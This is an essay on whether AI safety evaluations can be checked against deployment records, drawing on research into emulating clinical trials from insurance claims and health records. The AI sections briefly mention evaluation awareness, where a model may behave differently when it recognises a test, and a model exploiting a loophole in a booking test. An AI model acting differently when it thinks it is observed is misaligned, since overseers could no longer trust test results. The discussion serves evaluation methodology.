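# Reproducing AI safety evaluations from deployment records, and the precedent of clinical trials

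## Clinical trials, routine records and AI safety evaluations

A clinical trial is a planned test of a medical treatment on volunteers. A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Records made for other purposes also provide evidence about drugs and models once they are on the market. Hospitals and insurers keep records of the patients who take a drug, and AI companies keep records of people's conversations with a model. Medical researchers have studied for years how far such routine records can substitute for trials. *Feasibility of Using Real-World Data to Replicate Clinical Trial Evidence* (Bartlett, Dhruva and colleagues, 2019) found that only 15% of 220 US-based clinical trials could feasibly have been replicated from insurance claims and electronic health records. The study did not cover AI, so its percentage can't be applied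 to safety evaluations, but they raise the same question of whether routine records contain enough information to check a planned test.

### The randomised trial

Doctors may reserve a new drug for their sickest patients, or for those whose insurance covers it. If those patients then do worse than others, researchers cannot tell whether the drug or the selection is responsible. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments at random. With enough patients, the groups are alike in age, severity of illness and anything else that might matter, including things nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then attribute a difference in results to the difference in treatment. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what trials should measure, treats this inference as the purpose of a randomised trial.

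A trial's design has to specify who may enter, what they receive, what the other group receives and what counts as the result. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a guide to reporting trials, gives examples of how detailed these decisions are. The rules on who may enter are called eligibility criteria. One British trial of shoulder pain accepted adults whose rotator cuff disorder had begun within the past six months, and excluded anyone who had had a steroid injection or physiotherapy for the shoulder in that time. In a trial of antimalarial drugs, the treatment included three to five tablets a day for three days, depending on body weight, and clinic staff watched patients take the first dose. The other group's treatment, called the comparator, may be an older drug or a placebo. In the antimalarial trial, the placebo tablets looked the same as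 the active ones.

A trial's end point, or primary outcome, is the result that decides the trial, such as the change in systolic blood pressure between the first visit and a fixed later date. Investigators are supposed to name it in advance, because otherwise they could record many outcomes and report whichever looks best. Hopewell and colleagues cite a comparison of 102 trials with their original protocols, which found that 62% of the published reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

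Clinical trials are slow and expensive. Staff must find eligible patients, treat them by the protocol and bring them back for measurements that ordinary care would not include. Of the trials that Bartlett and colleagues examined, 30% enrolled more than 1,000 patients. Bartlett and colleagues also cite a figure of $22.4 billion for the pharmaceutical industry's spending on phase 3 and phase 4 trials (the late, large ones) in 2011. Estimates of the whole cost of developing a drug vary widely. Bartlett and colleagues quote $2.9 billion, while Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, estimated a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion for drugs approved in 2019, after allowing for abandoned candidates and the cost of capital.

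### Insurance claims and health records

An insurance claim is essentially a bill that a doctor, hospital or pharmacy sends to an insurer, with codes for the diagnosis, procedure or drug. An electronic health record is the clinician's working file. Some of it, such as laboratory values, is in structured fields that a computer can search, but much of it is free text, such as physicians' notes or radiology reports saved as documents. Real-world data is the usual name for health data that clinics and insurers collect in routine care or billing rather than for a study.

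Routine records are attractive because they already exist, cover very large numbers of people, and show how a drug is actually used, including by people who have other illnesses or miss doses. Speed matters too, because it can take more than four years to gather enough evidence for an official warning about an approved drug, according to Bartlett and colleagues. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs, to set up a programme to evaluate whether evidence from outside traditional trials could help support new uses of approved drugs or satisfy requirements for studies after approval. The provision, *Utilizing real world evidence* in the U.S. Code, did not change the standard of evidence for approving a drug.

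The FDA has since described the limits of these records in its guidance to drug companies, *Real-World Data* (2024). Nobody developed the records for research. They are created only when a patient deals with the health system, so they may omit over-the-counter medicines, vaccinations at work and treatment that a patient pays for privately. The guidance also distinguishes two kinds of missing information. In the first, a health record has a field for a laboratory result, but the field is empty because the doctor never ordered the test, the laboratory never ran it, or the result was lost. In the second, the record never had a place for the information. Researchers can study the first kind of gap and sometimes correct for it with statistics. The second is a defect of the source, so adding more patients of the same kind will not fix it, although linking the records to another data source might.

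### A safety evaluation, by example

The AI models discussed here are large language models, which take a written request (a prompt) and reply with text. A model can act as an agent if it is given tools, which are software functions it can call to search the web or change a database. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives an example in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

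With a small change, the developer could turn this into a safety evaluation that measures how often the agent pays out without verifying identity when an impostor presses it to. The developer picks one version of the model, since the next may behave differently. It writes 200 requests from invented impostors and builds a mock shop with a customer database, an identity check and a refund function. Because a model's output varies between runs, the developer gives the agent each request five times, for a total of 1,000 attempts. If the agent pays out without a check in 30 of them, the developer reports a rate of 3%.

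A grader, which can be a person, a program or a model, decides which 30 of the 1,000 attempts count as misbehaviour. In this case a short program could check for refunds with no identity check before them. Programs are fast and give the same verdict every time, but they can misjudge behaviour their programmers did not foresee. Anthropic describes an airline-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy, and so failed the test as written while getting the customer a better result. A second language model working from written instructions handles such cases better, but its verdicts can vary between runs, and developers need to calibrate them against human judges, who are slow and expensive. A reported rate therefore depends on the grader, and a different one might have returned 2% or 5% from the same 1,000 attempts.

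Graders may also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer and that developers often hide from users. This can help them distinguish an agent that overlooked the identity check from one that considered it and chose to skip it. In the OpenAI study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) similarly say that a grader can more easily judge whether a model misrepresented its uncertainty when the model's reasoning is visible.

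An evaluation with too few attempts can miss a rare behaviour. If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches 95% when p is roughly 3/n. Sheahan and Carroll use samples of about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% at least once. The refund test has 1,000 attempts, so the corresponding rate is 0.3%. An agent that pays an impostor once in a thousand tries could easily get a perfect score on this test, and a large shop would discover the problem within days.

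Even a correct count can mislead if the test is faulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, now analyses the transcripts of its evaluations as well as the pass rates, partly because software bugs sometimes stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise manage. In a safety test, the same kind of fault could make a model look safer than it is. For example, if the refund function in the mock shop is broken, an impostor won't receive any money even if the model approves the refund.

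### Deployment records

A test transcript, in Anthropic's usage, is the complete record of one attempt, including its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. A deployment record is what a company stores when people use a released model: prompts, outputs, tool calls, settings and any flags from automatic safety filters. The two can look much alike, since both may show, for example, a customer's message, a reply and an $80 refund.

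The tester wrote the impostor's lines and so knows that the customer was an impostor, but the deployment record shows only that somebody asked for money. If the company stored the agent's tool calls, a program can use them to find out whether the agent skipped the identity check. The tool calls don't show whether the payment went to a thief, or how many thieves tried, which anyone would need to know to calculate a rate comparable with the 3%. The record also holds only one attempt at each request, while the test had five.

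The state of the world outside the conversation is also hard to recover from a deployment record. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. An evaluator who built the database can check it, but someone reading the conversation a year later has only the agent's statement and perhaps a tool's reply, and the database has changed many times since. The record may also lack the chain of thought, and some companies will have deleted the whole conversation by then.

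A major advantage of deployment records is that the requests in them are real. Sheahan and Carroll note that the prompts in traditional evaluations can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that a model may recognise them as tests. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, weakens a test result because the model may behave differently when nobody seems to be checking. It is less of a problem with requests from ordinary use. OpenAI already uses such requests to test a new model before release. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another.

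### Why anyone would want to check a test against records

Money is a large part of why medical researchers use routine records instead of running trials. It matters less in AI, because rerunning a test is comparatively cheap. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford University, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. The paper describes this as a heavy burden by the standards of the field, but it is tiny compared with the cost of a drug programme. Somebody who has the old model, the prompts and the grader would usually do better to rerun the test than to approximate it from records.

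One reason to use deployment records is that a published safety claim is a claim about use. A developer who reports a 3% rate on invented impostors wants customers to infer something about real ones, and rerunning the test would repeat anything unrealistic in it. Weidinger and colleagues argue that developers should compare their pre-release results with monitoring after release and correct the tests accordingly. Their example is a model that writes code that passes its tests but that users often misunderstand and misapply, a failure that shows up only in use. They cite a precedent from medicine, in which reports to a US database of adverse events after vaccination helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. This led to a warning and an adjusted dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

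Another reason is that when an agent has done damage, investigators want to know what it saw and did, whether the developer's evaluations had covered that kind of case, and what they had found. Sometimes the evaluations had not covered it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use, by the company's own staff, of a model trained for long-running tasks. During that use, the company observed failures that its existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. It paused access and used what it had learned from them to build new evaluations before restoring limited access.

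Outside auditors would like to run the same loop. A government body, safety organisation or academic that doubts a developer's figure can test the released model, but cannot see how it behaves with the developer's customers. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at such a company, acknowledge that user conversations are private, that laboratories usually cannot share them, and that outside evaluators generally lack the raw chain of thought as well. The developer that makes a claim about a model in use therefore usually holds the best evidence for checking it.

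## What the 15 percent figure counted

Bartlett and colleagues read descriptions of 220 trials and judged whether insurance claims, or the searchable fields of American health records, would normally contain the information needed to copy each one. They did not analyse any patient data. The 15% therefore measures only feasibility, which is whether the records hold what a trial's design requires. They left to later work the question of concordance, which is whether a study of those records would agree with the trial. Some press coverage confused the two. Nobody had replicated any of the trials, but the headline of MedCity News' *Study finds real-world evidence replicates less than one-fifth of clinical trials* (2019) suggests that somebody had tried to and mostly failed. The article itself reported the finding correctly.

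### Seven journals and four tests

Bartlett searched for clinical trials published during 2017 in the seven general medical journals that were most cited in 2016: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet*, *JAMA*, *The BMJ*, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *JAMA Internal Medicine* and *PLoS Medicine*. The sample included only trials that measured a clinical outcome in patients and had at least one recruitment site in the United States, because records in other countries may have a different structure and the team had little experience with them. Of the 220 trials that remained, 204 were randomised and 147 tested drugs.

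Each trial then had to pass four tests, and one author checked every verdict that something could not be found in the records.

The test for the intervention was whether records would show who had received it. Many operations have billing codes, and drugs on the American market have National Drug Codes, but drugs that the FDA has not approved do not. All medical devices failed this test because the health system had not widely adopted identifiers that distinguish one model of implant from another. Most educational and behavioural programmes also lack a specific code. Some treatments, such as a scheme for managing Crohn's disease according to the patient's symptoms, failed because they depended on clinical details that the records lack.

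The indication is the condition for which a treatment is being tested. Diagnosis codes can identify people with psoriasis, but they do not record its severity, so they cannot show who would qualify for a trial of "moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis." Of the 24 trials that failed on the indication, 22 did so because of a severity grade or some other qualifier. The other two involved conditions with no code of their own, such as blunt trauma to the torso.

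Bartlett and colleagues took the eligibility criteria from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of trials, and required that records normally contain at least 80% of them. Most of the trials that fell short required a subjective score of disease or quality of life, and others required a scan, a tissue result or an unusual laboratory test.

Finally, the records had to contain at least one of the primary end points in the article's abstract. Deaths, hospital admissions, new diagnoses and laboratory values counted as available, but patients' reports of their symptoms and scores of how well they could function did not.

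| Requirement, applied in this order | Trials left | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 220 | |
| Intervention can be found in the records | 86 | 39% |
| Indication can be found too | 62 | 72% |
| At least 80% of eligibility criteria can be found too | 45 | 73% |
| At least one primary end point can be found too | 33 | 73% |

The intervention test removed 134 trials, while the other three together removed 53. Some of that difference is due to the order of the tests. A trial of an unapproved drug for severe psoriasis with a quality-of-life end point would have failed three of the tests, but it is counted only under the intervention test, which came first. Another order would have left the same 33 trials but divided the failures differently among the tests.

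### Which trials failed

A breakdown by type of treatment is more informative than the overall percentage.

| What the trial tested | Trials | Feasible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs without FDA approval | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Approved drugs, for a new use | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| Approved drugs, further study of safety or efficacy | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Approved drugs, compared with each other | 17 | 7 | 41% |
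| Approved drugs, bioequivalence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Clinical or surgical procedures | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Educational, behavioural or procedural programmes | 34 | 0 | 0% |
| Medical devices | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 5 | 2 | 40% |

About a third of the sample were trials of unapproved drugs, none of which could have passed. Doctors do not prescribe these drugs in ordinary practice, so claims and health records contain no data on them, just as an unreleased AI model has no deployment records. Of the 72 trials of approved drugs, 24 passed, or one in three.

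Bartlett and colleagues do not give an overall figure without the unapproved drugs, but from their counts it is 33 of the remaining 145 trials, or about 23%. Leaving out the devices and behavioural programmes as well gives 33 of 97, or 34%. These percentages rest on the same judgements about the trials and differ only in the denominator. The right one depends on the question. Someone asking how much of the research in leading journals could have come from routine records should use 15%. A regulator deciding whether records could replace further studies of a drug already on sale would learn more from the 6 trials in 13, although 13 is a very small sample.

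The choice of journals affects the result too. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that the most prestigious journals may be more likely to publish the pivotal trials that support a new drug's approval, which records cannot reproduce. A sample from less prominent journals might have contained fewer of these trials. It might also have contained more small trials. None of the 28 trials with 100 patients or fewer passed, compared with 17 of the 66 with more than 1,000. One possible reason is that large trials more often count deaths or hospital admissions, which records capture well, but the study did not test this.

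Andrew Norden, a neuro-oncologist and former chief medical officer of the health-data company COTA, also focused on the unapproved drugs when he criticised the study. He wrote in MedCity News' *A study showed RWE can replicate only 15% of RCTs* (2019) that the finding seemed accurate but answered a narrow question. (RWE is real-world evidence, or conclusions drawn from real-world data, and RCTs are randomised controlled trials.) In Norden's view, nobody needed a careful study to show that a drug has to be on the market for some time before anyone can measure its effects in ordinary patients. Companies like COTA rarely want to replace a trial. They use records to extend a trial's findings to patients it left out, or to provide a comparison group when randomisation is impractical.

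This is a fair description of the 75 trials of unapproved drugs, but it doesn't explain why 48 of the 72 trials of approved drugs also failed. Norden attributes much of the remaining failure to the indication and says that 62 of 86 trials failed on it. In fact 62 passed and 24 failed, so the article greatly overstates that obstacle.

### Why the authors call it a best case

Bartlett and colleagues describe 15% as probably a best-case estimate, because several of their rules let trials through that might fail in practice.

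They did not check whether any database held enough patients. A drug for a rare disease, or one that had just reached the market, could pass all four tests and still have too few users for a useful comparison. They also assumed that records could show an approved drug's use in a new disease, because doctors may prescribe it "off-label", outside its approved uses, but they did not look up how often doctors did so. Of the 33 feasible trials, 11 tested an approved drug in a new disease.

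Placebos are another difficulty, because the intervention test covered only the treatment under study. A trial could pass even if its other group received a placebo, which ordinary doctors do not prescribe and records therefore do not show. For this reason, *Translating evidence into practice*, which looked in health records for patients resembling those in landmark trials, used only trials that compared two active drugs. Ten of the 33 feasible trials had a placebo group. Excluding them lowers the count to 23 of 220, or about 10%.

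That may be too strict, since researchers can sometimes use patients on another drug as a substitute for the placebo group. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026), a set of slides on an FDA-funded project to emulate trials from real-world data, describes how the project's researchers used the diabetes drug sitagliptin in this way when they studied empagliflozin in heart failure. Because people take sitagliptin for diabetes, the comparison had to concentrate on heart-failure patients who also had diabetes, a restriction the original trial didn't need.

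Diagnoses are less certain in records than in trials. A trial may accept a heart attack only if the patient had particular symptoms and a particular pattern of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. An insurance claim shows only that somebody entered the code for a heart attack. Bartlett and colleagues treated the code as equivalent to the trial's diagnosis unless the trial's eligibility criteria spelled out the stricter definition.

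The 80% rule is generous in a similar way, because it gives every criterion the same weight. A trial with 20 criteria could pass with four missing from the records. That may not matter if all four are minor exclusions, but if one is the genetic marker that determines who responds to the drug, an emulation would study the wrong patients. Whether a trial passes also depends on how its investigators wrote the list, since they could state the same restriction as one item or as three.

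Later projects have gone further and checked feasibility in the data itself. The RCT-DUPLICATE researchers count the eligible patients, examine whether the treatment groups are alike and calculate statistical power before they compare outcomes. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy slides give the example of a lung cancer trial called FLAURA, with data sources that could all plausibly have passed a test on paper. One source passed the checks in the data. Another was too small, and its groups still differed after adjustment. A further source had a fault known as immortal time, a period of follow-up that patients had to survive to be included in the data.

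FLAURA also shows that feasibility depends on the database as well as the trial. *Systematic evaluation of data and trial fitness for oncology trial emulation* assessed 23 candidate cancer trials against each of six commercial sources of American health records. Bartlett and colleagues instead asked what such records normally contain. This is a reasonable way to survey 220 trials quickly, but it can't establish that a suitable database exists for any of them.

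### What could raise the figure

Other choices in the study pushed the percentage down. Perhaps the most important was ignoring free text, where doctors often record the severity of a disease or the reason for stopping a drug. Bartlett and colleagues knew that software could extract some of this, but judged that few health systems yet used it widely for research. They expected replication to become more feasible with such software, wider surveillance of medical devices, and more clinics routinely asking patients to report their symptoms.

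Linking records could also help, since a hospital may have a patient's test results while an insurer has a record of the prescriptions the patient collected. In *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, a review of how well such studies agree with trials, Hong, Jansen and colleagues (2021) suggest that 15% may prove an underestimate as linkage improves. They still think it reasonable to assume that most trials could not be reproduced with existing data.

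A drug's approval does not by itself make its trials feasible to emulate with real-world data. *Feasibility of Using Real-world Data to Emulate Postapproval Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (Wallach, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined 50 trials that the FDA had required for drugs it approved between 2009 and 2018 under its accelerated pathway, and found that none were feasible to emulate. This pathway allows a drug for a serious disease to be sold on the basis of an indirect sign of benefit, provided that the company then confirms the benefit in further trials. Four of the 2019 study's five authors took part, and the method was nearly the same, except that the records now also had to show the comparator.

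Wallach and colleagues report each requirement separately. Records could identify the indication in 12 of the 50 trials, the comparator in 22 of the 41 that had one, and the primary end point in 20 of the 49 with enough information to judge. Eligibility criteria were by far the hardest to identify, with only 2 of 46 trials reaching the 80% threshold. Four-fifths of the drugs were for cancers or blood diseases, and the trials tended to define their patients narrowly, by severity or earlier treatment, which a diagnosis code leaves out.

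They are also details that a cancer specialist would write in the notes. In a direct reply, *Feasibility of Using Oncology-Specific Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* (Wilson, Dye and colleagues, 2023) split the entry rules of 20 late-stage trials of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved in 2020 into 463 criteria. The researchers then judged whether a record system built for cancer clinics would contain each one, in structured fields or free text. Eighteen of the 20 trials reached the 80% threshold. Only four reached 100%, but all 20 did once the researchers excluded criteria about running a trial, such as a signed consent form.

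The rise from 2 in 46 to 18 in 20 is good evidence that free text matters, but free text can't be credited with all of it. The trials were different, the record system was specialised, and the judges all worked for Ontada, a company that holds such records and funded the study. Some of their verdicts look generous. For example, they counted a tumour-marker result as available even though a central laboratory had to run the test during the trial's screening period, and an ordinary clinic would have little reason to send a sample there. They did not check any patient records to see whether the information was there. They also left out end points, a requirement that had ruled out 29 of the 49 trials for which Wallach and colleagues could assess it.

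According to the review *Target trial emulation in oncology*, published emulations in cancer research are still limited in number and quality, perhaps largely because suitable data are scarce.

### A German count with a stricter rule

Norden had recommended using records as a comparison group, and researchers have separately counted how often this is feasible. Single-arm trials give every participant the new treatment. They are common when a disease is rare or quickly fatal, but researchers cannot tell from them whether patients improved because of the drug or would have improved anyway. One remedy is an external control arm, a group of similar patients from real-world data who did not receive the drug. In *Supplementing Single‐Arm Trials with External Control Arms*, Russek, Peltner and Haenisch (2025) investigated how often German records could supply one. They took single-arm trials from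 the European Union's registers for 2004 to 2023, including 379 on breast cancer and 11 on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a rare disease of the nerves that control movement.

Electronic health records could have supplied a control arm for 10 of the 379 breast cancer trials, or 2.6%. Insurance claims were suitable for two and the cancer registries for none. In a hypothetical exercise, linking all four sources raised the number to 17, or 4.4%. For ALS, claims were suitable for 2 of the 11 trials, and linking them to other sources added no more trials.

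One might have expected a higher share than in the American study, which lost 75 of its 220 trials because the drug was not on the market. That obstacle did not exist here, because an external control arm needs only untreated patients, and the treated ones come from the trial itself.

Russek and colleagues give two reasons why their figure was nevertheless lower. One is that single-arm trials need more and stricter eligibility criteria. A randomised trial can admit a fairly mixed set of patients because randomisation balances the groups. A single-arm trial has no such protection, so its investigators choose patients who are as alike as possible. About three-quarters of the breast cancer trials specified the tumour's status for HER2, a protein that determines which drugs are likely to work, and 84% required a score of how well the patient could manage daily life.

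The other reason is the rule for passing. The German team graded each type of criterion by its importance to the research question and by whether the records contained it or a reasonable approximation. A trial failed if even one crucial criterion was impossible to approximate. A trial with 19 of its 20 criteria in the records would easily pass the American test, but it would fail the German one if the missing criterion was crucial and had no reasonable approximation. A trial that lacks a third of its criteria fails the American test but could pass the German one if none of the missing criteria matters much. In this sample, the German rule was harsher. When Russek and colleagues recounted by the American method, they found more than 80% of the criteria in health records for a considerable number of the breast cancer trials, and they acknowledge that feasibility would improve on that measure.

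The 2.6% and 15% figures can't show that German records are worse than American ones, because the two studies differ in the diseases they covered, the type of trial, the part of the trial that records had to supply and the rule for passing. The studies are equally lenient in one respect, since neither checked whether enough patients would remain after applying all the criteria.

In the German figures, linking the four sources doubled the number of breast cancer trials whose important eligibility criteria were all available, from 35 with health records alone to 70. It barely changed the number with an available end point, which went from 90 to 93. Two-thirds of the trials used a standard set of rules to measure the share of patients whose tumours responded to treatment, and none of the sources recorded the response in that form. Even with perfect information on eligibility, no more than 93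 of the 379 trials could have had a control arm from these records. Russek and colleagues recommend that investigators who plan to use an external control arm consider the limits of the records from the start, when choosing eligibility criteria and end points.

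## Whether a trial that can be emulated gives the same answer

Trial emulation means answering a clinical trial's question from real-world data by copying the trial's design as closely as the data allow. Bartlett and colleagues judged how often records would permit this, but not whether the answers would match. Sometimes the answers differ widely. *Calibrating Observational Health Record Data Against a Randomized Trial* used health records to emulate KEYNOTE-189, a lung cancer trial. In the trial, adding an antibody drug to chemotherapy gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.49, meaning that patients who received the antibody died at about half the rate of the others. The emulation gave 0.95, or almost no benefit.

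Checking the data first can prevent some of these failures. Researchers tried to emulate FLAURA, a lung cancer trial with a hazard ratio of 0.80, in several databases. In the slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, the database that had passed the checks gave 0.78 and the one that was too small gave 0.97. The database with immortal time gave 2.93, which would mean that the drug nearly tripled the death rate.

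### Target trial emulation

Many recent emulations follow a method called target trial emulation. Lu and Wang, in *Benchmarking Observational Studies Against Randomized Trial Evidence*, associate it with a 2016 paper by epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* describes the method as two steps. Researchers first write the protocol of a trial that would answer their question: who may enter, which treatments they would compare, how they would assign patients, when follow-up would start and end, and how they would measure and analyse the outcome. Then they carry out the protocol as well as they can using existing records. The trial can be hypothetical, but if a real trial has addressed the same question, researchers can compare the two results. Lu and Wang call this benchmarking.

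Writing the protocol prevents some serious mistakes, especially about when follow-up starts. Suppose researchers count anyone who fills a prescription within a year of diagnosis as treated. A patient who dies in the second month, before filling one, counts as untreated, so the drug looks protective even if it does nothing. A protocol that starts follow-up when treatment is chosen removes this error. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Swedish emulation of IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation gave hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial, while conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

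A protocol cannot make doctors prescribe at random, however, so patients who receive a new drug may be healthier or sicker than those who receive the comparison drug. Their health is then a confounder, something that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. To deal with confounders, researchers often estimate each patient's probability of receiving the new drug, called the propensity score, from the patient's recorded characteristics. They then match each patient who took the new drug with one who had nearly the same score but took the comparison drug. The matched groups should be similar in the characteristics used to estimate the score, but they may still differ in characteristics that were not recorded.

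### The 32 emulations of RCT-DUPLICATE

The best-known test of whether emulations agree with trials is RCT-DUPLICATE, the FDA-funded project discussed earlier. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports its emulations of 32 drug trials in three American insurance-claims databases. The team kept only trials whose main features appeared in the claims and that passed the feasibility checks, so the results come from trials well suited to emulation. The rate of agreement cannot be multiplied by Bartlett's 15% to estimate how many trials could be correctly reproduced from records, because the two projects chose their trials differently.

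Thirty of the trials had already finished, so the team could have adjusted its methods until its results matched theirs. To prevent this, it registered a full protocol for each emulation before comparing outcomes between treatments. The counts it used to check feasibility also did not separate patients by drug.

Matching changed some results a great deal. LEADER, a placebo-controlled trial of a diabetes drug, had a hazard ratio of 0.87 for cardiovascular events. The hazard ratio in the database was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 afterwards, so most of the drug's apparent benefit before matching had come from differences between the two groups of patients.

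Wang and Schneeweiss had set three measures of agreement in advance:

- Significance agreement means that both results, with their 95% confidence intervals, lie on the same side of "no effect". The team also counted partial agreement, where a trial set out to show that a drug was no worse than its comparator and the emulation met that criterion but suggested that it was better.
- Estimate agreement means that the emulation's estimate falls inside the trial's 95% confidence interval.
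- Standardised difference agreement means that the gap between the results is no larger than chance could plausibly produce.

The standardised difference is calculated from the logarithms of the hazard ratios (HR) and their standard errors (SE):

z = (ln HR of trial − ln HR of database) / √(SE² of trial + SE² of database)

The results agree if z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. LEADER's 95% interval ran from 0.78 to 0.97, and the database's ran from 0.76 to 0.87. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors on the logarithmic scale, so the standard errors are 0.056 and 0.034, or 0.065 combined. The logarithms of the two hazard ratios, 0.87 and 0.82, differ by 0.059, and dividing that by 0.065 gives a z of about 0.9. LEADER also passes the other two measures. PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial, fails all three. Its hazard ratio was 0.80, a clear benefit, while the database gave 1.02, and z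 was −3.42.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance agreement, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| Correlation between results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

(The study's trial-by-trial results give slightly lower figures for the other 16 trials: 7 with estimate agreement and 10 with standardised difference agreement, or 44% and 63%.)

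How well the project did depends on the measure. Full significance agreement was only 56%, and partial agreement can be a lenient standard. For example, ONTARGET, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, found no difference between its treatments, with a hazard ratio of 1.01, while the database gave 0.83 with an interval well below 1. The pair still counted as a partial agreement, although its z was 3.46. The overall correlation is also sensitive to outliers, and removing one or two possible ones gave values from 0.44 to 0.86.

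The split into 16 and 16 should be treated with more caution, because the team devised it after the results were known. To count as close, an emulation had to match the trial at least moderately on both the comparator and the outcome, and well on one of them. It also had to avoid four difficulties that the team had met during the work, such as treatment that began in hospital. The team may therefore have partly fitted the rule to the failures it had already seen.

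Wang, Tang and colleagues have since applied nearly the same rule to a wider collection of 106 pairs of trials and emulations. Across all pairs, the correlation was 0.58 and standardised difference agreement was 79%. In the 62 close emulations, these figures were 0.83 and 87%. This is good support for the rule, although 29 of the pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE itself. All the emulations were done after the trial's results were public, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration, so researchers may have left some failures unpublished.

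### Why the answers differ

Some trials begin with a run-in, a period before randomisation when patients take a treatment and investigators decide who may continue. Two of the 32 trials, on asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), selected patients who had done well on a run-in treatment that was also one of the treatments being compared. This selection favoured that treatment, and claims data do not show which patients would have passed the run-in.

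Other trials made patients stop their usual medicine at randomisation. In one example from the Duke-Margolis slides, 38% of the patients had been taking a triple therapy before the trial. Patients who lose a medicine that was working may get worse for a while, which makes the other group look better. Doctors do not normally withdraw treatment this way. IMPACT, a COPD trial with this feature, had the largest disagreement in the project. The trial's hazard ratio was 0.85 and the database's was 1.13, both statistically significant but in opposite directions.

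Treatment that begins in hospital causes a different problem, because insurance claims do not record drugs given there. Three trials compared drugs that prevent blood clots after a heart attack or similar emergency. The emulations could follow patients only from their first prescription after discharge, so they missed everyone who died in hospital and the early days, when the drugs probably had much of their effect. The hazard ratio in PLATO, one of these trials, was 0.84, compared with 0.92 in its emulation.

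A poor substitute for placebo can make a drug look better than it is. The team chose substitutes that it expected to have no effect on the outcome, but in three diabetes trials the substitute was much cheaper than the drug under study. Patients who receive an expensive new drug may be wealthier, and claims data record wealth badly. SAVOR-TIMI, one of the three trials, found no effect on cardiovascular events, with a hazard ratio of 1.00, while the database analysis found an apparent benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.81.

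For PARADIGM-HF, the slides point to how the outcome was measured. The databases did not record causes of death, so the team had to count deaths from any cause, while trials had counted cardiovascular deaths.

Chance affects the trials as well as the emulations. Two EINSTEIN trials tested the same anticoagulant, one in patients with clots in the legs and the other in patients with clots in the lungs. Their hazard ratios were 0.68 and 1.12, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The database emulations gave 0.75 and 0.67. The lung results count as a disagreement, but the two emulations resemble each other more than the two trials do, so the disagreement may be due to chance in the lung trial rather than an error in its emulation.

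An emulation's result can also agree with the trial's even if the emulation is biased. The team checked 35 outcomes for which it knew roughly what to expect, and 29 came out as expected. One exception was pneumonia in the emulation of TRITON-TIMI, another trial of anti-clotting drugs. Neither drug should affect pneumonia, yet patients on one had 17% fewer hospital admissions for it than patients on the other, which suggests that the two groups were not comparable. The emulation's main result still agreed with the trial on all three measures. Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge that different errors can cancel out.

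Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results*, tried to identify which differences mattered most. Across 29 of the pairs, the results differed 1.9 times as much as expected from chance alone. This ratio fell to about 1.0, the level expected from chance, after accounting for three features: treatment that began in hospital, the withdrawal of existing medicines, and drugs whose effects took a long time to appear. Patients in ordinary care often stop taking such drugs before they benefit. The use of stand-ins for placebo explained surprisingly little of the variation.

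This neat result may be partly due to luck, because there were only 29 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations of features to choose from, although Heyard and colleagues used cross-validation to reduce that risk. In the larger collection, Wang, Tang and colleagues found no association between the withdrawal of medicines and disagreement. Their final model explained only about 10% of the variation.

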